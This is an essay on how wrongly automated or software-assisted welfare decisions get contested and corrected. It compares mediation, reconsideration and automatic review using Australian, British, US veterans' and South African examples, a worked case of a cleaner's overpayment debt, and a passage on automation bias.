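Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced an older tribunal in October 2024, is independent of the agencies whose decisions it reviews. Its staff include registrars, who hold conferences and conciliations to help the parties narrow the issues, identify missing evidence and look for an agreement. If these talks fail, the applicant can still get a fresh review from a Tribunal member. The Tribunal's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) lists 12,242 conferences and 923 conciliations for the year. Only 175 of the year's dispute resolution events took place in person.

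Under the *Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), the Tribunal can refer a case to talks at any time, and the parties who attend must act in good faith. What they say there is not admissible as evidence in the Tribunal or a court, although the parties can agree to admit particular evidence in the Tribunal's proceedings. This protection would encourage the cleaner to mention the second employer. It is less clear whether it would stop the agency from asking that employer for payroll records once it knew the name.

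The Act also allows neutral evaluation, in which the person conducting the process writes a report. The Tribunal can use this report unless a party objects before the hearing. A Tribunal member who has led the talks may also decide the case, but must step aside if a party objects promptly.

If the parties agree, the Tribunal can turn their agreement into its own decision without a hearing. They must put the terms in writing, sign them and give them to the Tribunal. If they signed during the talks, each side then has seven days to withdraw. The Tribunal must also be satisfied that a decision in those terms, or consistent with them, would be within its powers.

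This last condition stops the Tribunal from granting what the statute forbids, but it is a weaker check on whether the outcome is correct. In an ordinary review, the Tribunal looks for the "correct or preferable" decision, whereas here it only has to be satisfied that it could lawfully make the agreed decision. A debt based on a wrong but plausible income figure might pass. The Act also exempts agreed decisions from the usual statement of reasons, so the mistake may be hard to discover later.

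These rules come from the 2024 text, but the Federal Register of Legislation dates the current version to 18 May 2026. According to the Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026), a new amending Act requires the Tribunal to decide at least some migration cases on the papers, without a hearing.

People disputing a benefit decision do not normally start with a conference either. The agency does not usually take part in a first social security review, so the registrar has no other party to bring into talks with the applicant. Unless the Tribunal orders the agency to participate, the applicant can negotiate only after asking for a second review. First reviews of decisions by Centrelink, the Australian benefits service, made up 85% of the social security cases that the Tribunal finished in 2024–25. An Australian cleaner would therefore get a fresh review first and a chance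 to negotiate later. The Tribunal also reports more complicated disputes over income apportionment (the allocation of earnings to periods), which is what went wrong in the cleaner's case.

The Administrative Review Tribunal reports that 88% of cases in its dispute resolution statistics ended without a decision after a hearing. For social security the share was 80%, and the parties spent a median of 60 minutes in talks. A case can also end without a hearing when the applicant withdraws it or the Tribunal dismisses it, so these percentages are not success rates. The share of cases that ended by consent is more informative, at 71% for the national disability insurance scheme and 79% for workers' compensation, but only about a third for taxation and business. Tax disputes may leave less room for agreement because the statute fixes more of the result, though the Tribunal also describes them as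 complex and involving many documents.

More recent figures do not show whether the talks correct errors. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *ART Caseload 2026–27* (2026) gives a median of 10 weeks for social security cases and shows that 24% of the decisions under review changed. An agreed decision can count as a change, but the sheet does not separate agreed changes from those a member imposed. In 2024–25, social security cases that had talks took a median of 126 days, or 18 weeks, to reach the last round. Second reviews are probably harder than first ones, so the talks may not be why these cases are slower. None of the figures report AI-assisted decisions separately.

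### The cleaner's case with two endings

Suppose the cleaner has no payslips to hand and writes only that €2,400 cannot be right. A reviewer-mediator phones the cleaner, who explains that most of the year's work came after June and then hesitantly mentions a second employer in the spring. They agree that the reviewer-mediator may raise this with the authority.

In the joint call, the reviewer-mediator asks the official which document shows €1,000 for February. There isn't one, and the official sees that the system divided the yearly total by twelve. Both sides agree to wait two weeks for the payslips. These show €2,400 for January to June. The cleaner declared half of that, so the debt falls to €600. The official issues a new decision with the monthly figures, and the cleaner will pay €50 a month for a year.

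This is the same €600 that a good human review would produce, with instalments added. The conversation brought out the missing facts, but a reviewer could have learned them by telephone. Needing the official's agreement did not make the result more accurate.

In the other version, the cleaner is afraid to mention the second job and the official has a full caseload. Nobody asks about February. The official offers to halve the debt and accept €100 a month for a year, and the cleaner, who had expected to lose, signs with relief:

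overpayment = €1,200 − €600 = €600

The cleaner is still €1,200 better off than after the nominal review, which confirmed the whole debt, and may be happier than someone who received a correct but curt ruling. But nobody has found the error, so under the measure of wrong decisions put right, the case counts as contested but not corrected. The Australian seven-day withdrawal period would help only if someone explained the averaging to the cleaner during that week.

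The settlement is also legally doubtful. Working backwards through the benefit formula shows what income it implies:

0.5 × (income − €1,200) = €1,200, so income = €3,600

The system assumed that the cleaner earned €6,000 in those six months, but the payslips would have shown €2,400. Nobody believes the cleaner earned €3,600, so the authority had no basis for demanding €1,200 unless it had the power to waive part of the debt. A reviewer-mediator who had to enter each month's income next to the agreed amount would have noticed this, because there would have been no monthly figures to support that amount.

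## Who reaches the safeguard, and what happens while they wait

The cleaner objected in every version of the story so far, but many people who receive a wrong decision never do. Others object and then go months without money while they wait for an answer.

### Why people do not contest a wrong decision

People may not know that software played a part in a decision about them. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, promises in its *Personal information charter* to tell people more if it makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. The promise doesn't cover decisions an official made after software flagged the claim. *Social Security Benefits* (2025), Parallel Parliament's record of a July 2025 exchange, shows that an MP asked whether claimants are told when an algorithmic tool has assessed their claim. The minister pointed to the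 same charter, which is a general web page.

Knowing about the software may not be enough either. Lyons and colleagues describe how schools in Houston used a program to evaluate teachers and dismissed some of them. The program's maker kept its method secret, so the teachers could not properly challenge their scores until twelve of them and their union won in court.

The decision letter may not help much. *You reap what you code* (2023), by the British anti-poverty charity CPAG, explains that the law does not require the DWP to notify people in a particular form. Judges have repeatedly criticised letters that do not identify which earlier decision the new one replaces or when the change takes effect.

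The DWP's own researchers interviewed 37 people for *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) to learn why people do or do not object to decisions about Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit that helps with the extra costs of disability or long-term illness. Of the 37, 17 had asked for a review and 20 had not. Some could not remember the letter mentioning a right to challenge. The deadline for requesting a review is one month, although the DWP may accept a late request for good cause. People still waiting to see a specialist had little evidence to send by the deadline.

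Requesting a review also takes effort. One person went into work while ill to use a printer, and another spent an hour and 45 minutes on hold. Both persevered, but others were already worn out by the application or expected the same answer again. "If you challenge something, it's a fight," said one person who had scored zero points and did not ask for a review.

There were too few interviews to show how common each obstacle is. Human officials made all of these decisions, but a deadline or a missing printer would make it just as hard to object to an automated one. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users, 245 of whom chose not to appeal when a platform removed content. Some did not know how to appeal or expected no reply. People may try harder to keep a benefit than a post, since losing a benefit is usually more serious, but they may also have less energy to spare.

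Fear can also keep people from seeking a review, sometimes with good reason. The cleaner has an undeclared second job, and in some countries a reviewer can increase a debt.

### Review on request, automatic review and an offer of mediation

If review happens only on request, the affected person has to overcome all these obstacles. An authority can make this easier by enclosing the review form with the decision, as some people the DWP interviewed suggested, or by accepting requests online. It can also extend the deadline. But the person still has to suspect a mistake and decide that objecting is worth the trouble.

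In an automatic review, the authority re-examines certain decisions without waiting for an objection, such as every debt above a set amount. Nobody misses out because they misread a letter or gave up after the first refusal. But the reviewer starts without the person's evidence, such as the cleaner's payslips. A reviewer who recognises the average can ask for them, though some people who would never object will not answer this letter either. Automatic review therefore works best for errors that are visible in the authority's own records. For other errors, the authority has to ask the person a specific question, and answering it is at least easier than writing an objection.

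Offering mediation widens access only if the authority does so before people have to object, because a later offer does not help those who stayed silent. An offer sent with the decision, preferably followed by a phone call, could reach people who do not know what went wrong, since they can ask to talk without making a legal argument. Asking to talk may also seem less confrontational than objecting.

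Having to talk is an obstacle for some people. Several people told the DWP that discussing their circumstances by phone made them feel vulnerable, while others with cognitive difficulties found speaking easier than typing. A joint meeting with the authority probably takes more courage than filling in a form, and someone who has already lost a review may see mediation as yet another stage. A gentler procedure therefore does not necessarily attract more people.

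### Mandatory reconsideration in Britain

Anyone who disputes a PIP decision must ask the DWP for a mandatory reconsideration before appealing to an independent tribunal. The DWP then reviews the whole case, including the health assessor's report and any new evidence, without involving a mediator.

DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) gives official figures for England and Wales to April 2026. In the last three months, the DWP received 74,000 requests and completed 91,000, including some from its backlog. It changed the award in 26% of completed cases, excluding withdrawn cases, compared with 28% over five years.

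The DWP also tracks decisions from the health assessment to the tribunal. The figures below cover decisions from January 2021 to December 2025, with reconsiderations and appeals counted up to March 2026.

| | Initial decisions | Reviews of existing awards |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Decisions that people asked the DWP to reconsider | 20% | 12% |
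| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Completed reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals in which the DWP gave way before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Decisions overturned among those that reached a hearing | 65% | 80% |

The share that led to an appeal includes people whose award changed but who wanted more. Even if every appeal on an initial decision came from the 84% whose award stayed the same, about 60% of that group had not appealed to the tribunal by March 2026. Many may have accepted a correct decision, but some probably gave up on a good case. Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with benefit claims, wants reconsiderations to correct more wrong decisions earlier.

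A change in 2019 suggests one way to do this. The DWP began contacting people during the reconsideration, by phone or in writing, to collect further evidence. The share of awards it changed rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. The DWP had no control group, so other changes may have contributed to the rise, and the share later fell again. Still, the rise fits the cleaner's case, where a short call brought out the missing facts.

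The PIP figures describe human decisions, in which a health professional recommends a score and a DWP case manager decides. Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, is more automated. According to CPAG, the system calculates awards and collects employees' earnings from the tax authority, but officials still make many other decisions. *Universal Credit and automated decision making* describes how the system uses these earnings data to adjust the monthly payment automatically.

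The DWP also uses machine learning to look for fraud in Universal Credit. According to Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*, a model scores each advance payment request for risk, and staff review requests that score above a threshold. The DWP maintains that it does not use AI to replace human judgement when it determines or denies a payment.

No published figures separate Universal Credit reconsiderations by how much of the decision was made by software. Successful reconsiderations rose from 50,000 in 2019–20 to 110,000 in 2024–25, according to unpublished DWP data in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. The source does not give the number of requests, and far more people now receive Universal Credit, so the rise does not show that reviewers have become better at finding errors.

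### Why the success rates are hard to compare

Tribunals overturned 65% of the initial PIP decisions they heard, while the DWP changed 16% of those it reconsidered. The two groups of cases differ, so the gap doesn't mean that tribunals are four times as good at finding errors. People are more likely to go on to a tribunal if they have a strong case, new evidence, an adviser or more stamina. Because of this selection effect, the success rate depends partly on who remains in the procedure.

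Suppose reconsideration fails for 100 people, 40 of them appeal, and 26 win, a success rate on appeal of 65%. Even if the tribunal never makes a mistake, the number of wrong decisions among the 100 could be anywhere from 26, if the 60 people who didn't appeal all had correct decisions, to 86, if all of their decisions were wrong. The success rate alone isn't enough to determine where in that range the number falls.

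Selection can also lower the rate, because the DWP concedes some appeals before the hearing, and these are presumably among the strongest. A tribunal may also hear evidence that the DWP never had, so a successful appeal does not prove that the earlier reviewer was careless.

People requested a reconsideration of 20% of initial PIP decisions, and 16% of completed reconsiderations led to a change, which is about 3% of all initial decisions. Tribunals overturned another 3%, so the two stages changed roughly the same number of decisions despite their very different success rates.

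The same caution applies to comparisons between benefits. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) gives success rates at hearings of 67% for PIP and 45% for Universal Credit in April to June 2026. The lower rate for Universal Credit, the more automated benefit, does not establish that it has fewer errors, because its claimants may appeal for different reasons or find it harder to show what went wrong.

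Campaigners and authorities can both misuse such figures. Campaign for Disability Justice's *The Timms Review* (2026) states that over a quarter of PIP decisions "that are checked" are wrong. The qualifier matters because the DWP reconsiders the decisions people dispute, not a random sample. A minister would make the opposite mistake by citing the 3% that tribunals overturn as the error rate, because that would count everyone who gave up as correctly refused.

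Mediation statistics have the same problem if people choose whether to take part. A fair comparison would assign similar disputes to review or mediation at random and count people who drop out.

### Payments, debts and deadlines during the wait

UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) reports that 88,500 Universal Credit and 71,000 PIP reconsiderations were outstanding in October 2026. The median PIP wait for new claims fell from 87 days in October 2025 to 43 days in April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*, which links the improvement to more decision-making staff. The tribunal is much slower, and social security cases that ended in April to June 2026 had taken an average of 37 weeks. About 129,000 other cases were still open.

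Someone wrongly refused the standard daily living rate of PIP loses £76.70 a week. After 43 days of reconsideration and 37 weeks at the tribunal, they would be about £3,300 short, not counting the time they took to lodge the appeal. They would normally receive the arrears if they won, but would have to manage without the money until then.

Interim protection means temporary measures that limit this kind of harm. What it can achieve depends on the decision. If an authority stops an existing benefit, the law can require it to keep paying until the review is over, although the person may have to repay the money if they lose. If the authority refuses a new claim, suspending the refusal does not produce a payment, because there was none to continue. The person would need a provisional payment or a faster decision.

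An additional stage can remove existing protection. British claimants of Employment and Support Allowance, a sickness benefit, could receive payments during an appeal but not during the reconsideration they had to complete first. In 2020 the High Court held that making these claimants wait for a reconsideration unlawfully restricted their access to the tribunal. Mandatory mediation could create the same gap if payments resumed only once the person reached court.

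For a debt, the main issue is whether collection stops during the wait. Suppose the authority deducts €100 a month from the cleaner's benefit during a 37-week wait. After eight deductions, the cleaner has paid €800, which is €200 more than the correct debt. A later refund does not undo a missed rent payment. The authority may fear that people will object just to postpone payment, but it can reduce that risk by deciding quickly.

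Starting a review or mediation does not by itself stop collection. When people must request a review, the safest rule is to pause collection automatically from the day the objection arrives, because people may not know they can ask for a pause. A reviewer-mediator can propose a pause in the first call, but without such a rule the person depends on the authority agreeing to it. Automatic review offers the simplest protection if the authority completes it before collecting anything, and it would then cover even people who never object.

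Data protection law may also offer some help. The DWP's charter says people can ask the department to restrict the use of their personal data while it checks a disputed entry. This could be useful if a match concerns the wrong person, but it is less useful to the cleaner, whose yearly income is correct.

People also need protection from missing the deadline for going to court. In Britain, the time limit for a benefit appeal starts after the mandatory reconsideration, so delays by the DWP do not use it up. With an optional review or mediation, the person could lose the right to go to court while waiting for an answer, unless the law pauses the deadline, as the Council of Europe recommends for mediation. If a review is automatic, the person may not know about it, so the authority should send them the result and a new deadline, even if the decision is unchanged.

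### What happens to 1,000 wrong decisions

The table below applies the measure of wrong decisions corrected to invented numbers. Each row starts with the same 1,000 wrong decisions. For automatic review, "examined" includes cases in which nobody objected.

| Design | Examined | Error found | Decision corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict review on request | 200 | 160 | 152 |
| Mediation with high take-up | 500 | 200 | 180 |
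| Mediation with modest take-up | 300 | 120 | 108 |
| Quick automatic review | 1,000 | 200 | 190 |
| Strict review with high take-up | 500 | 400 | 380 |

The strict reviewer finds the error in 80% of cases and corrects 95% of those. The mediator finds it in only 40%, and the authority agrees to correct 90% of those. Each wrong decision that enters the strict review therefore has a 76% chance of correction, compared with 36% in mediation:

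0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36

Mediation needs about 2.1 times as many participants as the strict review to correct the same number of decisions (0.76 ÷ 0.36). With 500 participants, mediation corrects more decisions than the strict review, but with 300 it corrects fewer. If the strict review attracted 474 people, mediation could not correct as many decisions even if all 1,000 took part.

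The automatic reviewer examines every case but finds only 20% of the errors. It still corrects more decisions than the strict review on request, which examines 200 people's cases thoroughly. The two would correct the same number if the automatic reviewer found 16% of the errors, since 1,000 × 0.16 × 0.95 = 152.

The last row is the most encouraging. If the authority makes a strict review as easy to enter as the popular mediation, perhaps with a phone call and a longer deadline, the number of corrected decisions rises from 152 to 380. An authority can therefore benefit from mediation's easier access without adopting mediation as a whole.

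But better access may make each review less thorough. Suppose the 1,000 wrong decisions are among 10,000 decisions, and reviewers have 1,000 hours in total. If people contest 200 wrong decisions and 300 correct ones, each case gets two hours. Automatically reviewing all 10,000 leaves six minutes per case, which may be enough to notice a duplicated record but not to collect payslips and work out what someone earned each month. The authority could hire more reviewers, or limit automatic review to decisions that stop a payment or create a debt above a set threshold. With that limit, the cleaner's €2,400 would be properly examined only if it exceeded the threshold.

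## Whether the error is found

A person can object on time, keep their benefit during the wait and still lose because nobody notices the error. Finding the error is the middle step (F/C) in the formula for wrong decisions put right. How often a reviewer or reviewer-mediator finds it depends heavily on the kind of error, because the evidence for different errors is in different places.

### Four kinds of error and what reveals them

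Errors in the data about a person are often the easiest to find. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which pays benefits to veterans and their families, has a system that scans death certificates and claim forms, extracts data from them and applies fixed rules. If the system misreads a date, a reviewer can see this by comparing the scan with the extracted value. An error is harder to find if the record is wrong but consistent, such as when a stranger's wages are recorded under the cleaner's tax number. Talking to the cleaner helps, because they will say at once that they never worked for the stranger's employer. The reviewer may need the matching log to learn how the two records became linked, but can correct the debt without it.

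When a circumstance is missing, the data are accurate but leave out something that changes what they mean. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with little or no income. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that the automated check could treat any bank deposit as income, even a temporary loan or money the applicant received for someone else. A reviewer with the bank statement sees the amount and date of a payment, but probably not the reason for it. The applicant can easily explain the reason, but may need a message from the lender to prove it. Technical evidence about the software would not show why the payment was made.

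A wrong legal rule in the software is difficult to see because the file looks orderly and every figure follows from the one before. The reviewer has to compare what the program did with what the statute requires. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), the VA's system granted some survivors a benefit without medical evidence connecting the death to a disability from military service. A reviewer who looked for that evidence would notice it was missing. Someone has to read the software's rules to learn whether it lacks the right rule or applied it to bad data. A conversation with the official seldom helps unless the person brings an adviser, since few people know the statute well enough to correct an official.

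These errors can overlap. The borrowed money is a missing circumstance in one applicant's case, but a rule that counts every deposit as income is wrong for everyone. The cleaner's payslips show the error in one debt, but the monthly averaging behind it is a fault in the rule.

A single file may not show that a model is biased or inaccurate. Suppose a risk model wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 honest claimants in one district and 150 of 1,000 in another. A reviewer who gets one of the 150 files can establish that this claimant was honest and undo the consequences. But the file may look just like one of the 50, and the claimant does not know how the model treated people elsewhere. Someone can find the threefold difference only by comparing the districts, which requires data on people who never objected.

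The reviewer also does not see the cases that the software did not select. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) makes this point about social networks, where moderators judge only the posts that the system passes to them. A benefit reviewer who sees only flagged claims cannot tell whether the model flags the right ones.

### How people treat a machine's recommendation

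Even when the evidence is in the file, a reviewer may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because they prefer their own judgement. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a large experiment on both tendencies in hiring and lending, conducted by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

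Researchers first measured how hard 500 people worked at a laboratory task and how trustworthy they were in a trust game. They used these data to train two recommendation systems, a generic AI designed for accuracy and another designed for fairness with respect to gender and nationality. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to, some with an AI recommendation and some without.

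The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. The generic AI favoured men and Germans, and its advice shifted the professionals' choices against women and Italians, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Choices made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, but some professionals overrode its advice in line with their own prejudices.

Participants interviewed later believed they were better than AI at judging individual cases. They also tended to put their employer's interests before fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. An official worried about a savings target might behave similarly, though the experiment did not test this.

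The result applies only partly to administrative review. The participants worked in human resources and banking, not for a benefit office, and they chose between candidates before anyone had a decision to contest, without evidence such as payslips from a rejected candidate. Some participants also criticised the candidate characteristics and the format of the recommendations. The experiment measured discrimination, which even a careful person may be unable to see in one file, so it doesn't show how often a reviewer would overlook a wrong income figure. The result is still evidence against the assumption that adding a human is enough to correct a biased system.

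The evidence on public officials is thinner. Gaudeul and colleagues cite work by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), who found that whether police officers followed AI advice depended on whether it matched their professional intuition. If benefit reviewers do the same, one who already suspects the claimant will accept a high fraud score and question a low one. Telling that reviewer to think independently of the computer would not help much.

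An audit of the VA comes closer to an ordinary benefit decision. In December 2021 the department introduced a tool that collects blood pressure readings and related data from treatment records and puts them on a summary sheet for its claims staff. For the VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023), auditors examined two batches of 30 sheets and found 11 deficient ones in the first batch and 17 in the second. The inaccuracies led staff to wrong decisions in more than a quarter of the 60 claims, which means at least 16:

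share of deficient sheets that led to a wrong decision = 16 ÷ 28 ≈ 57%

So the human check often failed when it was needed. But the audit had no comparison group of staff working without the tool, and it did not separate staff who trusted the sheet from those who had no time to open the medical records. The tool may also have improved since the audit.

People can approve decisions without checking them even when no AI is involved. In 2024 the VA Office of Inspector General received an allegation that a manager in Philadelphia let a senior employee "blindly" approve hundreds of disability decisions a day. The resulting report, *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025), concerns a second check on other people's work. Automation bias is therefore only one explanation for a poor check, and replacing the software would not fix the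 others.

### What changes when the person has objected

Gaudeul and colleagues use the term "ex-post oversight" both for reviewing an AI suggestion before anyone acts on it and for reviewing a decision on appeal. These are quite different tasks for the person doing them. An official who checks outputs before the decision usually has nobody pointing to a mistake, whereas a reviewer on appeal has a letter in which the cleaner says that the income for January to June cannot be right.

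The reviewer's cases also contain a higher proportion of errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and people contest 40 of the wrong decisions and 60 of the correct ones. An official who approved all 1,000 outputs unread would be wrong 5% of the time and might never notice, while a reviewer who confirmed all 100 contested decisions would be wrong 40% of the time. The reviewer therefore has much better reason to look for errors.

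The reviewer may mistake a computer's result and a colleague's signature for two independent opinions. If the colleague only copied the result, the signature adds no evidence. A record of what the colleague checked when making the first decision would help.

Experiments on checks before a decision therefore probably overstate how often reviewers miss an error that the person contesting the decision has clearly identified. There is less reason to expect reviewers to do better when the model is biased, because the objection is unlikely to describe the bias.

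### Veterans' claims in the United States

The VA uses automation differently for disability claims and survivors' claims. FedScoop reported that an official told Congress a trained employee, not AI, decides every disability claim. The software helps with the stage before the decision. About 80% of the 600,000 pending claims were waiting for evidence, and Paul Shute, a former VA director of benefits automation, told The War Horse that collecting and making sense of the evidence took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending. Automating this work is a sensible way to save time, but if a medical record is missing, the employee can make an honest decision that is wrong.

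Complaints about the technology grew during 2026. In July, a congresswoman said VA employees were reporting that claims-processing tools produced incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). In November, Hogan (2026) reported in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* that, according to employees, mistakes by a tool meant to speed up claims review could cause errors and delay or deny benefits. Employees are well placed to notice such mistakes, but their accounts do not establish how many wrong decisions the tool caused.

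Haste could also explain inaccurate decisions. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) connects them with the effort to clear pending claims. Haste is hard to separate from reliance on the tool because an official in a hurry is more likely to accept what the tool has found.

The VA expects automation to reduce errors and deliver benefits faster, according to budget plans reported by Government Executive (2026). Testing whether errors fall requires a reliable count, and an agency's count of its own errors should be treated with some caution. For over a decade, the Board of Veterans' Appeals published accuracy rates of 91 to 95% for ordinary appeals without AI, but researchers found that it counted errors very leniently, according to Medical Xpress (2019). Ho, one of the researchers, said that intensive review of these appeals by an elite group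 of attorneys had little effect on errors.

It may take someone with data on many claims to find errors that individual reviewers miss. Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, reported on an insider whose data showed that an AI tool was hurting veterans' claims. Neither a veteran on the telephone nor a reviewer with one veteran's file could have produced those data.

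The automation goes further for survivors' claims: when a claim meets all the rules, the system grants the benefit, authorises the payment and writes the letter without human involvement. It sends all other claims to staff, so it never refuses a claim by itself. The VA Office of Inspector General drew two samples of 80 from an estimated 8,100 automated grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. The evidence supported most of the grants. But the auditors estimated that at least 190 involved improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million, and that at least 8,000 had some legal or procedural fault.

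Many of these faults concerned paperwork, such as disabilities listed in the wrong order on an internal form, so they do not show that 99% of the decisions were wrong. Other faults matter to anyone who wants a review. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, so the survivor cannot tell what else the system considered. At least 7,000 notices lacked the favourable findings, which are facts the VA has accepted in the person's favour, such as their marriage to the veteran. Later decision-makers must normally respect these findings, so a survivor who disputes the starting date of the payments should not have to argue about the marriage again. But the survivor may not know that the VA has already accepted it.

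Some survivors may also have received too little, because the system set the wrong starting date or left out an allowance for people who need a carer. They have little reason to suspect an error in a letter that grants their claim, and the VA's quality checks might not catch it either. The checklist for automated decisions focused on whether the system had extracted the data, followed its own rules and reached the right result. It required less scrutiny of the evidence and the letters than the ordinary checklist did. An analyst reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, but staff closed the report that month without changing the system. The auditors still found similar errors in decisions from autumn 2025.

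A veteran or survivor who disagrees with a VA decision can request a higher-level review. A more senior employee then decides the matter afresh, using only the evidence that was in the record when the earlier decision was made. The person can ask for an informal telephone conference to point out errors of fact or law, but must file a supplemental claim, a separate procedure, to add evidence. If the reviewer finds that the VA neglected its duty to help collect evidence, the case goes back so that staff can collect it.

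If the tool overlooked a blood pressure reading, the veteran can use the conference call to tell the reviewer which page it is on, and this may save hours of searching. But the evidence is fixed, so the reviewer cannot rely on a new doctor's letter explaining why the readings were low on certain days, however convincing it is. The conference also isn't mediation, because the reviewer decides and nobody is looking for a joint solution.

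### South Africa's social relief grant

South Africa launched its relief grant in May 2020. According to Wits University, regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the automated checks as definitive. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. That fall gives an idea of how many people a faulty check could affect, but not of how many the system wrongly refused.

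Applicants also had to appeal online. The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, which challenged the regulations, objected that people could not submit new evidence on appeal. This rule is particularly damaging when the error comes from a missing fact. An appeal body can repeat the bank check and find the same deposit, but it cannot learn that the money was a loan, so even a human review would not be useful in such a case.

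allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports that the organisations told the court that the databases had a 33% error rate through wrongful exclusion and that 99% of appeals failed. These are the organisations' claims, not court findings. A high rejection rate alone could mean that most refusals were correct. But if one third of the people who appealed had been wrongly refused, 100 of every 300 appeals should succeed, and a 1% success rate gives only three. Even if all three were among the 100, the appeals process would miss 97% of the errors.

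In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It ordered the government to allow applications in person, raise the income threshold in line with the cost of living and progressively increase the grant. Judge Leonard Twala said the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people*). The judgment does not make all automated decisions unlawful, but Gaffley takes it as a reason to monitor them closely.

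The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The judges asked whether people without phones, internet access or digital skills could fairly use the online system, and whether the existing kiosks and assistance were enough (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The National Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year. By 25 November, the court had not given its judgment (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people were receiving the grant then.

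Applying in person would let someone explain a deposit to an official, but that would help only if the official could accept the explanation and depart from the result of the bank check.

### Whether a conversation finds more errors

Supporters of mediation can reasonably argue that people reveal more in a conversation than on a form. This argument fits the rise in changed awards after the DWP began contacting people during reconsiderations. But the officials who contacted them were reviewers who could change the award, so the rise supports talking to the affected person rather than giving the case to a mediator.

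Clyde gives a different reason for dialogue. He argues that people want humans involved in decisions because they want to understand the decisions and argue about what justifies them. He thinks computers are probably better than people at calculation. His argument is about what makes a decision acceptable, and it is not evidence that discussion will uncover a wrong number.

Which procedure finds more errors probably depends on what went wrong. Let p be the share of contested errors that are wrong data, and suppose that all the others are missing circumstances. Then:

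F/C = p × share of data errors found + (1 − p) × share of missing circumstances found

The detection rates in the next table are invented. The reviewer who works from the file finds 80% of data errors but only 20% of missing circumstances. The reviewer-mediator studies the file less closely and finds 50% of data errors and 70% of missing circumstances. Another reviewer examines the file and also calls the person, and finds 80% of data errors and 70% of missing circumstances.

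| Procedure | Errors found if 70% are wrong data | Errors found if 30% are wrong data |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the file only | 62% | 38% |
| Mediation with a lighter check of the file | 56% | 64% |
| Review of the file and a call | 77% | 73% |

With these numbers, reviewing only the file finds more errors than mediation if wrong data make up more than 62.5% of the errors. The reviewer who calls does best in both columns. A reviewer-mediator who examined the file just as thoroughly could match that result, so finding errors depends on combining the two sources of information, not on seeking an agreement.

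The example leaves out wrong rules and biased models because a conversation between people who all accept the software's method is unlikely to expose either. Such a conversation can even make matters worse. A patient reviewer-mediator might take the cleaner through the authority's calculation, from the yearly income to the debt, in steps that are easy to follow. The cleaner, who had feared an accusation of fraud, might be so relieved to understand the letter that they withdraw the objection.

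The authority can record this mediation as a success. It ended in an agreement without concession, meaning that the authority changed nothing and the person accepted its explanation. That is a good outcome if the decision was correct. Here it was wrong, and the only person who knew when the money came in has stopped asking about it, so the error is less likely to be found than it was before the conversation.

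The reviewer-mediator could have avoided this by working out the debt from the payslips before explaining the authority's calculation. With a risk score, there may be nothing to recalculate, so the reviewer-mediator would need to know how often the model is wrong about people in similar circumstances. If the authority cannot provide that error rate, the reviewer-mediator should not present the score as a reason to accept the decision.

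## Unequal power and the mediator's double role

The cleaner and the official both willingly signed the agreement that halved the cleaner's debt. Much of mediation's appeal comes from this mutual consent, but two American critiques from the 1980s cast doubt on the value of consent when one side is much stronger. The critiques concern lawsuits rather than benefit offices, but they also fit the case of someone who needs money now and faces an authority that holds the data and the model.

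### Fiss on bargains between unequal parties

In *Against Settlement*, legal scholar Owen Fiss (1984) argues that the terms of a settlement depend partly on what each side can afford. He objects to the view, common among supporters of settlement, that both sides estimate what a court would decide and agree on roughly that to avoid a trial.

A poorer party may be less able to gather and analyse the information that would help them predict the result. The authority in the cleaner's case has the tax records, the calculation and the results of earlier objections, while the cleaner has a letter. Suppose that contesting the debt costs the cleaner €150 in unpaid time, and that p is the chance of success as the cleaner sees it. Success means a debt of €600 and failure a debt of €2,400:

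expected cost of contesting = p × €600 + (1 − p) × €2,400 + €150

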